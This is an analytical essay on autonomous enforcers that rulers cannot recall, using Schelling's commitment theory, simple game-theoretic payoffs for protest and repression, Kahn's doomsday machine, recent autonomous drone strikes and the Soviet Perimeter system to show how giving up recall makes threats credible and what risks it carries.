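# Autonomous enforcers that rulers cannot recall, and how they bind rulers as well as subjects

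## Why rulers have trouble making threats and promises believable

An autonomous enforcer is a machine that selects its own targets and applies force to them on a ruler's behalf. The ruler may be an elected government or a junta, and the targets may be the ruler's own subjects or foreign opponents. Police officers and soldiers are enforcers too, but a ruler can normally recall them, which means stopping or redirecting them after they have been sent out. A non-recallable enforcer is an autonomous enforcer that its ruler cannot stop in real time.

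Strategists have seriously considered deliberately giving up the power to recall an enforcer, even though losing that power looks like a defect. The most famous example is the doomsday machine of the Cold War, a device that would retaliate whether or not anyone still wanted it to. They considered this because a ruler makes a threat or promise at one time and has to act on it later, when doing so may no longer be worthwhile.

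### The commitment problem

Suppose a ruler warns that troops will shoot if a crowd occupies the capital's main square. If the ruler values an empty square at 10, expects shooting to clear it nine times in ten, and puts the harm from a massacre (foreign sanctions, a general strike) at 12, then shooting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 12 = −3, while leaving the crowd alone is worth 0. Organisers who can guess at these figures will occupy the square, and the ruler will let them. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, set out the same arithmetic for states, where a challenger is willing to fight only if the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the harm it expects from war.

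Promises fail in a similar way. The ruler could offer amnesty to everyone who goes home. But once the square is empty, the ruler would gain by arresting the organisers before they can try again. The organisers expect this, so they stay. Both sides might prefer a lasting amnesty to a long occupation, but they cannot get one because promising it now does not stop the ruler from wanting to break the promise later. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

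The crowd also doubts the threat because it doesn't know how much the ruler values the square. A ruler who valued it at 30 would get 0.9 × 30 − 12 = 15 from shooting, and so would shoot. But as Sterbenz and Trager explain, a ruler who doesn't intend to fight also gains from a threat that people believe, and so has an incentive to bluff. Both rulers make the same threat, so the crowd disbelieves it even when it is sincere.

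Lowering the cost of force eases these difficulties even if a ruler can still recall the forces he sends. If machines cut the cost of clearing the square from 12 to 2, the first ruler's payoff from doing so becomes 9 − 2 = 7, and the threat is worth carrying out. Sterbenz and Trager expect autonomous weapons to have this effect when a strong state threatens a weak one. They expect a much smaller effect between opponents who can devastate each other, because most of the cost of war then comes from the enemy's retaliation. Any weapon that lowered the cost of force would have the same effect, including a remotely piloted one with a working radio link.

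### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

The strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat, deterrence and compellence. Deterrence aims to prevent an act that has not yet happened, while compellence aims to change behaviour already under way (Lonergan 2025, *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*). A ruler who warns people not to occupy a square is using deterrence, and one who threatens to remove protesters already camped there unless they leave is using compellence. If the ruler has to use force, deterrence has failed, whereas a compellent strategy can include some limited force.

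Either form needs a credible threat, meaning one that the target expects the ruler to carry out if the target does not comply. It also needs assurance, meaning the target's confidence that no harm will follow compliance. If the police are going to beat people who stay at home as readily as people who march, the threat gives people no reason to stay at home. Every threat therefore includes a promise not to harm those who comply, and that promise has the same commitment problem as the amnesty.

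Discussions of machines can easily overlook reassurance. Lonergan suggests that autonomy may make threats more credible if the other side can see the capability, but may also ruin reassurance if nobody can easily reverse the machine's decisions. Even uncertainty about whether anyone can reverse them may be enough to ruin it. Lonergan offers these as propositions for testing, and they fairly describe the trade-off in using an enforcer that nobody can recall.

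### Tying hands and sinking costs

A commitment device is an arrangement made now that removes or penalises a choice one would otherwise make later. The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song even though it drew sailors to their deaths. He knew the song would make him want to steer for the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast, told them to ignore any order to release him, and stopped their ears with wax. The wax mattered as well as the rope, because the crew might have obeyed him if they had heard him.

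Few rulers can physically bind themselves to their word, so they usually stake something or spend something instead. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes the two. A leader *ties hands* by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader later fails to follow through. Fearon's example is audience costs, the punishment that a domestic public imposes on a leader who threatens and then backs down. A leader *sinks costs* by spending money at the outset, for instance on mobilising troops, that cannot be recovered whatever happens next.

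Suppose the first ruler in the square example, who would lose 3 by shooting, publicly vows to shoot if the crowd comes, and would lose 5 in authority by breaking the vow. Backing down is now worth −5 instead of 0, while shooting is still worth −3, so the vow changes the ruler's choice from backing down to shooting. If the crowd understands this and stays away, the ruler loses nothing by the vow. If the crowd comes anyway, the ruler ends up with −3, where silence would have left 0.

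Now suppose the same ruler spends 5 on moving armoured brigades into the capital and, for simplicity, that the brigades do not make shooting any easier or more effective. Shooting is now worth −8 and backing down −5, so the ruler still backs down. A sunk cost like this lowers both payoffs equally, so it cannot make an unwilling ruler willing to shoot.

A costly display can, however, show which sort of ruler the crowd is facing. Suppose the price of the display rises to 11. The ruler who values the square at 10 would lose by paying it even if the crowd believed the display and went home. The ruler who values the square at 30 would pay, since clearing it without a massacre is then worth 30 − 11 = 19, against 15 from shooting. A crowd that sees a ruler spend 11 can therefore conclude that this ruler values the square at 30. Sterbenz and Trager state the same condition for any costly signal,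 that the price must be high enough that bluffers would not pay it even if the bluff were going to work.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between commitment and signalling. Tying hands is a way of committing, and sinking costs is a way of revealing what one already intended. Real measures often do some of each. Sterbenz and Trager give the example of tripwire forces, small garrisons placed near a border that are too weak to stop an invasion. Keeping them there is a sunk cost because it requires money and puts lives at risk from the first day. It also ties the home government's hands, because soldiers' deaths in an attack would make it politically very hard to stay out of the war.

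Sterbenz and Trager point out that when states tie their hands by staking their reputations on a threat, war often becomes more likely, because a government that has misjudged its opponent can no longer settle quietly. A ruler who has made a vow can still break it and accept the consequences, but a ruler who has handed the threat to a machine beyond recall cannot back out.

### What the ruler can still do after sending an enforcer out

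For this purpose the useful way to sort enforcers is by what remains in the ruler's power once they have left the barracks.

A ruler who relies on people to enforce orders can usually call them off, provided the new order reaches them. But they may also stop on their own, as soldiers and police sometimes do when they refuse to fire on a crowd.

*Recallable machines* include those that a human steers remotely and those that run by themselves but have a working stop command. The ruler can still call off the operation. The ruler also has less reason to worry about refusal, though the pilot of a remotely steered machine may still have scruples.

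*Non-recallable machines* neither refuse nor stop. They are the subject here, and it is easy to mix them up with autonomous weapons in general.

The confusion comes from the most common way of classifying such weapons. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, describes a scale drawn up by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. With a human "in the loop", a person selects and engages each target. With a human "on the loop", the machine does so, but a supervising person can override it. With the human "out of the loop", the machine does so without that supervision. The scale classifies weapons by who makes the targeting decision, not by whether a commander can recall them. A drone that chooses every target itself may still have a radio that lets a commander order it home. An artillery shell selects no targets, but nobody can call it back once it is in flight.

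The formal power to recall a weapon can also become less useful in practice. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships, which shoots down incoming missiles, has a setting in which it finds and engages them automatically, because waiting for a sailor's approval could mean losing the ship. Leys observes that once events happen faster than people can react, a person supervising the weapon becomes irrelevant at best. The crew can choose the setting beforehand but may have no time to correct a particular shot.

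Leys treats a swarm designed to be unable to communicate with its commanders as a separate and extreme case. He borrows a comparison with the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting long after the Second World War ended. He notes that such a swarm was not the aim of CODE, a Pentagon research project on drones that can find and attack targets with little or no contact with an operator. Deploying a swarm that cannot be recalled would mean giving up an option to end hostilities. An army can also lose that option unintentionally if an enemy jams its signals or destroys its satellites.

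### Deployment as of late 2026

There is no known case of a government policing its own population with armed machines that it cannot recall. The evidence for this is indirect, but it comes from organisations that would have strong reason to publicise such a case. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) treats autonomous weapons in law enforcement as something to expect. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) refers to their "potential use" in policing and border control, while noting that other kinds of drones are already used for both. These organisations could have missed a secret programme, or one in a country closed to outside investigators.

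The armed police machines on record in the United States are remotely controlled. In 2016, Dallas police became the first to kill a suspect with a robot, which they used to detonate explosives during a standoff with a sniper (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). Blad (2026) reported in Education Week that eight schools in Florida and Georgia had agreed to test remotely piloted drones that would fire pepper balls at a school shooter and ram him. Few laws prevent police from going further. San Francisco banned its police from using deadly force by robot in 2022, but EFF, a digital-rights group, argued in June 2026 that whether American police arm their drones depends more on manufacturers' scruples than on legislation. At the end of November, Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, still found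 no laws protecting US residents from enforcement by armed drones and robots.

The closest thing now in use to an enforcer that cannot be recalled is a weapon of war. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the drones carried cameras and a minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars but no antenna to contact an operator, and none of the half-dozen or so in the group transmitted radio signals. An operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, where it selects its own final target, in this case probably propane tanks. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts consider these the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. The account relies on Ukrainian officials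 and investigators, who are a party to the war, though the reporters saw and photographed the computers in two similar drones.

Ukraine seems to have done this earlier. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years before, in which ten drones killed at least two combatants after software had identified the targets. Such attacks remain exceptions. Meduza reports that, up to August 2026, machine vision was used on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, to keep a drone locked on to a target that an operator had already chosen.

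The Zaporizhzhia drones could not be recalled because they had no antenna. The most likely motive was to leave the enemy no radio link to jam. The drones were still not the kind of enforcer that could back up a ruler's threat. They were beyond recall only for the length of a flight, and the people at the petrol station had received no demand that they could have met to save themselves. The enforcer that strategists have in mind would wait, perhaps for years, for a trigger, a condition fixed in advance on which it applies force.

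## How giving up recall makes a threat believable

To see what giving up recall adds to a threat, first suppose that a ruler sets an autonomous enforcer to attack any mass protest in the capital but can still recall it.

The opposition moves first. It can stay at home or mount a challenge, an open act of defiance such as a mass protest. If it challenges, the ruler either uses force or makes a concession, such as an early election. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

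| Outcome | Ruler | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 10 | 0 |
| Challenge, then concession | 4 | 5 |
| Challenge, then repression | 1 | −15 |

The ruler would most like there to be no protest in the capital. Once one has begun, though, he would rather concede than repress it, because clearing the square would also bring strikes and sanctions.

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means working out the last move first. A ruler who can recall his forces will concede, whatever he said beforehand, because conceding gets him 4 rather than 1. The opposition can foresee this, so it challenges him and gets 5 rather than the 0 it would get by staying at home.

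If the last move belongs to a machine that will attack any protest and that the ruler cannot stop, the opposition gets −15 from protesting and 0 from staying at home. It stays at home, provided it knows that the ruler cannot stop the machine. The ruler gets 10 without the machine ever firing.

The ruler has gained 6 by losing the power of recall. In most decisions an extra option does no harm, since one can leave it unused, but this one does harm because the opposition expects the ruler to use it. The power of recall is an example of Schelling's point that in bargaining, "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he says he had this idea in graduate school, and he quotes that phrase from his later published work.

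### How likely the machine must be to act

The machine need not be certain to act. Suppose that it attacks with probability q whatever the ruler wants, perhaps because its sensors might miss a protest or because a stop signal sometimes gets through. In the remaining cases the ruler decides, and concedes. The opposition's expected payoff from a challenge is then

5(1 − q) − 15q = 5 − 20q.

If q is 0.1, a challenge is worth 3 on average and the opposition goes ahead. At 0.25 it is worth nothing, and above that the opposition does better by staying home. A slightly more than one in four chance of repression is therefore enough to prevent a protest that would otherwise be sure to win a concession.

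Below that threshold, the machine only lowers the ruler's expected payoff. At q = 0.2, it does not deter the opposition, and the ruler expects 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4, instead of the 4 he would get with full recall.

For other payoffs, let B be what the opposition gains from a concession and P what it loses from repression, both compared with staying at home. A challenge is worth (1 − q)B − qP, which falls below zero once q exceeds

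q* = B/(B + P).

In the example, the threshold is 5/(5 + 15) = 0.25. A harsher machine lowers it. If P were 45, any probability above 0.1 would be enough to deter people. Worse conditions at home raise the threshold. Suppose a food shortage makes staying at home worth −5 instead of 0, and the other two outcomes don't change. A concession is now 10 better than staying at home and repression only 10 worse, so the threshold doubles to 0.5, although the machine is the same. If staying at home became as bad as repression, the machine would deter nobody.

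The formula treats the opposition as a single planner who decides by the average expected outcome. People in a real crowd have very different amounts to gain and lose, so some will turn out at odds that keep others at home.

### Chicken and the discarded steering wheel

Schelling worked out this logic with nuclear powers in mind, and the usual illustration is a game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, they crash. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car where the other driver can see it. The other driver then has to swerve to avoid a crash, because the first no longer can. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) credits Schelling with this image.

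Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, assigns payoffs to this kind of crisis. A side that backs down alone loses 1 and its opponent gains 1. If both escalate, each loses 5, and if neither does, each gets 0. When neither side can commit itself, in the solution Slantchev finds most reasonable, each escalates one time in five, for an average payoff of −0.2. But if one side first destroys its own ability to back down, the other backs down because it prefers losing 1 to losing 5, and the committed side gains 1.

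In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling compares this with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which the party responsible for a collision is the one who could still have prevented it after the other no longer could. In a conflict, the side that leaves this last chance to its opponent often has the advantage. Gandhi's followers did so when they lay down on railway tracks. If a train can stop faster than people can get out of its way, only the driver can prevent their deaths.

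Lying down in front of a vehicle works only if the driver can stop. The tactic would fail against an enforcer that the ruler cannot recall, because nobody on the ruler's side could prevent the bloodshed once the protesters had lain down. The protesters would have the last chance to avoid it, before they entered the square.

Governments have sometimes tried to make soldiers' orders irrevocable. Schelling cites a Norwegian directive of 1949 that told officers to mobilise if the country came under attack, whether or not the government gave the order, and to assume that any order to stop was false. A Swiss order of April 1940 told every soldier to treat any sign that Switzerland would not fight as enemy propaganda. Schelling thinks such orders were mainly meant to maintain discipline and morale, but might also help deter an attacker. Like the wax in the ears of Ulysses's crew, they are meant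 to keep soldiers from heeding a later order to stop. Soldiers can still decide for themselves to stop, however, and an attacker may count on that.

A machine removes the doubt about whether a ruler will carry out a threat. The political scientist Dan Reiter wrote in 2025 that giving a computer the power to carry out a commitment is perhaps the most extreme way of tying hands, because "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Schwartz and Horowitz, who quote him, point out that other common methods, such as letting junior officers launch missiles or staking a leader's reputation, still require a person to decide to launch. People also have to build an automatic system and switch it on, and its program may let them override it. The ruler therefore still makes a choice, but if there is no override, he makes it before the challenge, when he doesn't yet know whether the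 threat will work.

If both drivers throw away the steering wheel at once, they crash. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines two people bargaining by post in a society where a certain phrase makes an offer unbreakable from the moment of signing. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then no deal is possible. Schelling also describes union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks until the leaders could not call off a strike even if they wanted to. If protest leaders did the same while the ruler was switching on a machine, the result could be a massacre that neither side wanted.

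In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling argued that making a nuclear threat irrevocable would not be crazy, provided the Soviets understood what would follow from breaking the rules and could control themselves. The second condition is harder for a protest movement to meet than for the Soviet government, because anyone can join a protest.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

A driver without a steering wheel is certain to crash if the other driver doesn't swerve. Few governments would dare to commit themselves to nuclear war in this way. Schelling proposed instead a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener creates a risk that defiance will lead to disaster and gives up control over whether it does.

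Schelling explained the idea with climbers near a cliff edge, where one person's fall would endanger another. A climber cannot frighten a companion by walking towards the edge on firm ground in calm weather, because nobody believes he will jump. He can if the stones are loose and the wind is gusty, because he might slip.

In *We haven't got but one more day*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain why a threatener would want it to be less than certain that a threat will be carried out. The size of a threat matters because the threatened disaster may actually happen, either because the opponent defies the threat or by mistake even though the opponent complied. A sensible threatener therefore makes the smallest threat that works. If only an enormous threat is available, the threatener can shrink it by making it uncertain.

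Two changes to the challenge game show this. Suppose repression would set off a civil war, making it worth −100 to the ruler instead of 1, and there is a one in ten chance that the opposition will challenge him whatever he does. With a machine that is certain to act, he expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, so he would do better to keep recall, concede and get 4. With a machine that acts with probability 0.3, which is still enough to deter an opposition that weighs its chances, he expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 100), or about 6.3. Any probability q between 0.25 and roughly 0.52 leaves him better off than recall would.

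President Kennedy needed to find such a range in October 1962, when he blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union withdraw its missiles. As Dixit and colleagues put it, the risk of war had to be high enough for the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to comply and low enough for Kennedy to tolerate. On the day the blockade began, Kennedy thought the chance of war was 20 per cent. A later estimate attributed to him was between one in three and even.

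Daniel Ellsberg, then a young member of a government working group, and his immediate superiors had put the chance at between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, reasoning that the weaker Soviet side would have to back down. He later decided that the higher figures were right, because he had not known how far the leaders were losing control. The US Navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures, despite the defence secretary's explicit instructions to be gentler. A local Soviet commander shot down an American spy plane after reading his orders more broadly than Moscow had intended.

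Neither leader could set the level of risk, so Dixit and colleagues model it as rising each day regardless of what the leaders want. Each leader can choose only whether to give in. Kennedy could have ended the risk himself by giving up the blockade and accepting the missiles. A programmed machine might let a ruler fix the probability in advance, which Kennedy could not do, but a ruler who has sent out a non-recallable enforcer can no longer end the risk alone and has to rely on the opposition to stay at home.

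### Threats that are cheap to carry out

All of this assumes that the ruler would rather not carry out the threat. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) listed four remedies for a threatener in that position: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what it would be rational to do, and seeming (or being) irrational. None of them makes carrying out the threat less harmful to the threatener.

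Autonomous weapons might do that, as in the example of the square, even if the ruler can still recall them. Schelling also describes a driver who keeps his steering wheel but has insured himself against every possible loss. Other drivers who know this give way, because he has no reason to avoid an accident.

Suppose that in the challenge game, machines raise the ruler's payoff for repression from 1 to 5. This is more than the 4 he would get by conceding, so the opposition does not challenge him, and a ruler with full recall gets 10.

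Sterbenz and Trager point out that the United States lost a tenth of its aircrew in Vietnam but no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015. Those drones had remote operators, so protecting pilots did not require giving up control. A government that can fight with so few losses also needs to do less to prove that it is willing to fight. Sterbenz and Trager argue that moving autonomous weapons to the border may be enough to convince a weak state, whereas the government might once have had to risk soldiers' lives to be believed.

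They also expect some unwelcome effects. Strong states may start making threats over minor disputes that were not worth a war before. Their diplomacy may also become less convincing. Diplomats often persuade by taking a risk, such as the risk that a harsh demand will drive the other side to find allies, and an overwhelmingly strong state risks very little by making demands. It may have to stake its reputation instead, which adds to the risk of war.

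*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country and gives some support to the argument about cost. It finds that cheaper fighting would give America's rivals slightly more reason to attack the third country, though the effect is not guaranteed. It also suggests that the United States could make its commitments more credible by reducing the cost of mobilising.

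Cheap weapons do much less to make threats believable between opponents who can devastate each other. Sterbenz and Trager suggest that credible deterrents between such opponents may require systems that can act even after an enemy has destroyed the government. Such a system would make a threat believable much more by preventing the ruler from backing down than by reducing the ruler's losses in a fight.

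### When giving up recall adds something

Whether giving up recall helps depends on what the ruler would choose once challenged. A ruler who gets 1 from repression and 4 from conceding ends up with 4 if he keeps recall and 10 if he gives it up. If repression gave him 5 instead, he would end up with 10 either way. He would then gain nothing by giving up recall, and he would lose the ability to stop the machine if it made a mistake.

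He might still gain from the machine if the opposition underestimated him. If it thought there was only a one in ten chance that he was willing to repress, it would challenge him, because that is below the threshold of 0.25. A machine that acts with probability q whatever he wants raises the chance of repression to 0.1 + 0.9q, which passes 0.25 once q exceeds one in six. A reputation for ruthlessness can therefore lower the q he needs, and an opposition that already put the chance of repression above 0.25 would stay at home without any machine. A ruler who is willing to repress can also prove it by making a visible sacrifice, which leaves him free to stop the repression.

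Some devices work automatically and do little harm. Schelling notes that American tanks sent to control riots could threaten people with machine guns, but that this threat may be too drastic for rioters to believe. The tanks therefore had a bumper that gave an electric shock. Nobody had to decide to use it, and the shock was mild enough that a crew would have had little reason to hold back anyway.

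Sterbenz and Trager write about states, but their distinction between weak and strong opponents also applies to a ruler's own subjects. Repression is risky for a ruler partly because soldiers may die or refuse to fire. Machines reduce that risk whether or not anyone can recall them, but they don't protect the ruler from a general strike or foreign sanctions. A population that can impose such losses is like a strong foreign state here. A ruler who fears those losses has the most to gain from giving up recall, and would also suffer the most if the machine fired.

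## Doomsday machines and the Soviet Perimeter system

In 1960 Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to discredit the idea of a nuclear threat that no one could recall by taking it to its extreme. Many people pictured nuclear war as one automatic, unstoppable exchange, and Kahn described the machine a government should want if it thought deterrence should work that way. In the 1970s Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter, a real system that people have compared with Kahn's machine ever since. However, Perimeter solves a different problem, and its Soviet form seems to have left the last step to people.

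### Kahn's machine

The doomsday machine comes from Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War*, and Air Force Magazine reprinted an abridged version of the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn 2014). Kahn supposes that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. The builders protect it from attack, perhaps by burying it thousands of feet down, and connect it to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors across the country. They program the computer to set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the United States. After that, no president or general decides whether to set it off. If the Soviet leader orders an attack, he and his whole population will die with everyone else.

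If the machine needs five explosions to trigger it, a single accidental explosion won't set it off, but neither will an attack with four bombs.

*Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of Kahn's writings, lists six traits that Kahn wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable. The doomsday machine does well on the first four. It is frightening because it threatens extinction, and inexorable because nobody has to decide to retaliate after the bombs have gone off. It is persuasive because an enemy who knows about it does not have to guess whether a president would retaliate. It was also relatively cheap, as it would have cost about a fifth of what the United States then spent on defence in a year.

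The doomsday machine does worse on accidents. Kahn calls it an almost ideal deterrent against direct attack, "barring such things as coding errors", and treats those errors as an important technical problem. Wohlstetter also cites Kahn's account of a choice between two deterrents. One is invulnerable but carries a 1 per cent risk of accidental war, while the other is safe from accidents but could be defeated by a clever attack. Most people chose the second. If the 1 per cent were an annual risk, the chance of at least one accident in 50 years would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent.

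Kahn rejects the machine because it fails on the sixth trait, control. He accepts that it gives deterrence the best chance of working, but says one must still consider what happens if deterrence fails. The machine would then kill too many people, and nobody could intervene.

Giving the final decision back to people wouldn't satisfy him either, because he doubts that NATO, the United States or even the Soviet Union would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. His objection about control therefore covers both whether anyone could stop the machine and who would have that power.

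Kahn used to avoid discussing doomsday machines because he feared that some colonel would draw up a formal requirement for one, but everyone he spoke to found the idea unacceptable. He thought that most decision-makers would rather run a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate an enemy to the point of surrender, than buy one. Apart from morality and politics, his main reason was that both superpowers had too much to lose. He was less sure about other countries. In a passage Wohlstetter quotes, he imagined a nation rich and skilled enough to have advanced weapons, and "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all".

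### A machine that enforces a criminal code

Kahn's first machine deters only a direct attack on the United States. He invented the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine to see whether the same principle could also prevent severe aggression against other countries, and even minor provocations.

The computer in Kahn's hypothetical doomsday machine has everything it needs to be "well-informed" about world affairs. The United States writes a criminal code for the Soviet Union (or China) that lists in detail every act the Soviets may not commit, and warns them that the machine will blow up the world if its computer detects any violation. Americans could then, in Kahn's mocking phrase, "relax forever our interest in defense".

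This machine is the closest thing in the classic literature to an automatic enforcer of rules, combining a published code with constant surveillance and a penalty that no judge or official can waive. Its computer would have a much harder task than the first machine's. Sensors can count nuclear explosions, but deciding whether a government has broken a rule against aggression takes judgement. Someone would have to decide in advance whether shipping arms to rebels or sending soldiers without insignia counts as aggression. The Soviets would also have a strong incentive to look for harmful acts that the code did not list.

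The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine threatens certain destruction for every offence, however small, which is a far larger penalty than deterrence requires. As in the challenge game, a harsher punishment can deter at a lower probability, so a tiny probability of extinction would be enough. Wohlstetter quotes a related point from Kahn, that the certainty of a small punishment may be the better deterrent for a criminal, but nations may respond better to a small risk of utter destruction.

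Kahn expected the Soviets to respond by rushing to build their own machine, and both sides to race to publish their code first. The two codes would almost certainly contradict each other, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the opponent to build a doomsday machine. Once both machines were running, each country would be violating the other's code, and neither could withdraw its own.

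Kahn wrote that many people would regard building a doomsday machine as the most provoking thing an opponent could do short of an attack, and that some would find it worse than an attack because it might kill more people. A rival would then have a reason to strike before the machine was finished. Kahn also wrote that most neutral peoples did not feel the dispute was theirs "but feel it is their world", so their countries would object too.

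His last objection is that a single failure would be final. A criminal justice system regularly makes mistakes, but it can release or compensate some of its victims. A machine with one penalty for every offence cannot correct its first mistake, and a longer code gives it more ways to make one. An enforcer that shot at protesters would do much less harm than Kahn's machine, but the people it killed by mistake could not be compensated either.

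### How Perimeter works

Soviet planners in the 1970s worried more about whether their country would be able to retaliate than about whether its leaders would be willing to, which is the problem Kahn's machine addresses. They feared a decapitation strike, an attack that would kill the leaders or cut their communications before anyone could order retaliation, as Khodorkovsky (2026) explains in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*

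Perimeter is better known in the West as the Dead Hand, but Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, distinguishes the two. Perimeter is one of several communication systems that can deliver a launch order. The Dead Hand is the general Soviet approach to command, which Russia still seems to follow and which lets an order go out even if the leadership is dead. The system also includes reserve command posts, some underground and some in aircraft.

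The sequence starts with activation, when the general staff, the highest military body, sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station, according to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). The message contains part of the codes that normally prevent lower ranks from launching missiles without permission. Podvig calls this the preliminary command and says that the national leadership would normally issue it only after the early-warning system had detected an attack. The command makes a later launch possible without a further order from the top, but doesn't launch anything itself.

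"Fail deadly" is the reverse of "fail-safe". Under the American fail-safe procedure of 1958, bombers could not fly past a holding point to their targets without a further order from the president. In Perimeter, once the Soviet general staff has sent its message, silence from the leadership becomes one of the conditions for launching.

The fullest description of the next step comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, and *Retaliatory Strike* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta, repeats it. Sensors measure ground tremors, radiation and air pressure for signs that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil. If the readings appear to show a strike, the system checks whether it can still reach the general staff. If it can, and between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, it switches itself off on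 the assumption that someone is alive to give orders. If it cannot, it passes the authority to launch to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

Accounts differ on who that is. Blair mentions a small team, Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes three officers, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) describes one man with a launch button.

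In the last step, command rockets take off, carrying radio equipment instead of warheads. Blair says they send firing signals to the nuclear missiles below during a flight of about 30 minutes. Surviving missiles in silos then launch without any action by their crews. Later versions can also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers, according to Podvig.

The Soviet Union rehearsed Perimeter's launch sequence on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart and at first saw nothing unusual about them. Blair reconstructed the exercise from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. The general staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which sent the launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The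 rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, which flew from its silo to a target area in Kamchatka. Perimeter entered service in January 1985.

The test showed that the relay could work at least once in peacetime, but it could not show how reliably the sensors would distinguish an attack from something else, or what a crew would do if it believed Moscow had been destroyed.

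Perimeter leaves a living ruler with much more control than Kahn's machine does. A Soviet leader could decline to activate it, and if he did activate it, he would lose control of the decision to retaliate only if he died or was cut off. Perimeter therefore does little to make a reluctant leader's threat more believable, because an enemy who spared the leader and his telephone lines would still face someone who could choose not to retaliate.

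### How automatic Perimeter is

Blair described a machine that needed only a small team "to carry out certain mechanical procedures" and was otherwise completely automatic. Khodorkovsky reports that Blair's source was Yarynich, who later clarified that the people in the bunker still made the final decision. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) gives a similar account, in which Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but built one with duty officers in it. Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about Perimeter for Wired in 2009, interviewed Yarynich and a second Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, who both told him that it was never meant as a doomsday machine of the usual kind. These accounts are not independent, since Blair, Hoffman and Thompson all relied on Yarynich.

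The accounts are also more similar than they look. Blair's version has people in the bunker too, and the accounts disagree about whether those people may refuse. An officer who must turn a key when three lights come on is carrying out a mechanical procedure if he obeys, but he can still decide not to.

The Soviet Union is the only government known to have come close to building a nuclear enforcer it could not recall, and its officials seem to have been wary of taking that step. During the design phase, planners considered a version of Perimeter in which the command rockets would launch by themselves unless a stop order arrived within a set time. They abandoned it because they might not be able to stop the process, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026).

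In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was not getting enough attention. Under it, leaders would have switched the system to automatic mode when war seemed imminent and told the enemy that they had done so. This would have been much closer to Kahn's machine, though leaders would have given up human control only during a crisis. Podvig takes the memorandum as evidence that the system did not run in automatic mode at the time.

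Podvig has softened his position. In 2006 he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". In September 2026 he wrote that the wider command system could in principle run with no human input after the preliminary command, and that this capability had existed in the 1980s. He was responding to Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who had helped to upgrade the system. Khalin wrote that it could now work in both an "automated" mode, in which a person makes the final decision, and an "automatic" mode, in which the launch follows once the programmed conditions are met. His account is good evidence that Russia has an automatic mode, but it doesn't show that anyone has chosen to use it.

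Podvig doubts that it matters much whether an operator in a reserve command post deep in a mountain turns a key on seeing a red light, or a signal from the light turns the key directly.

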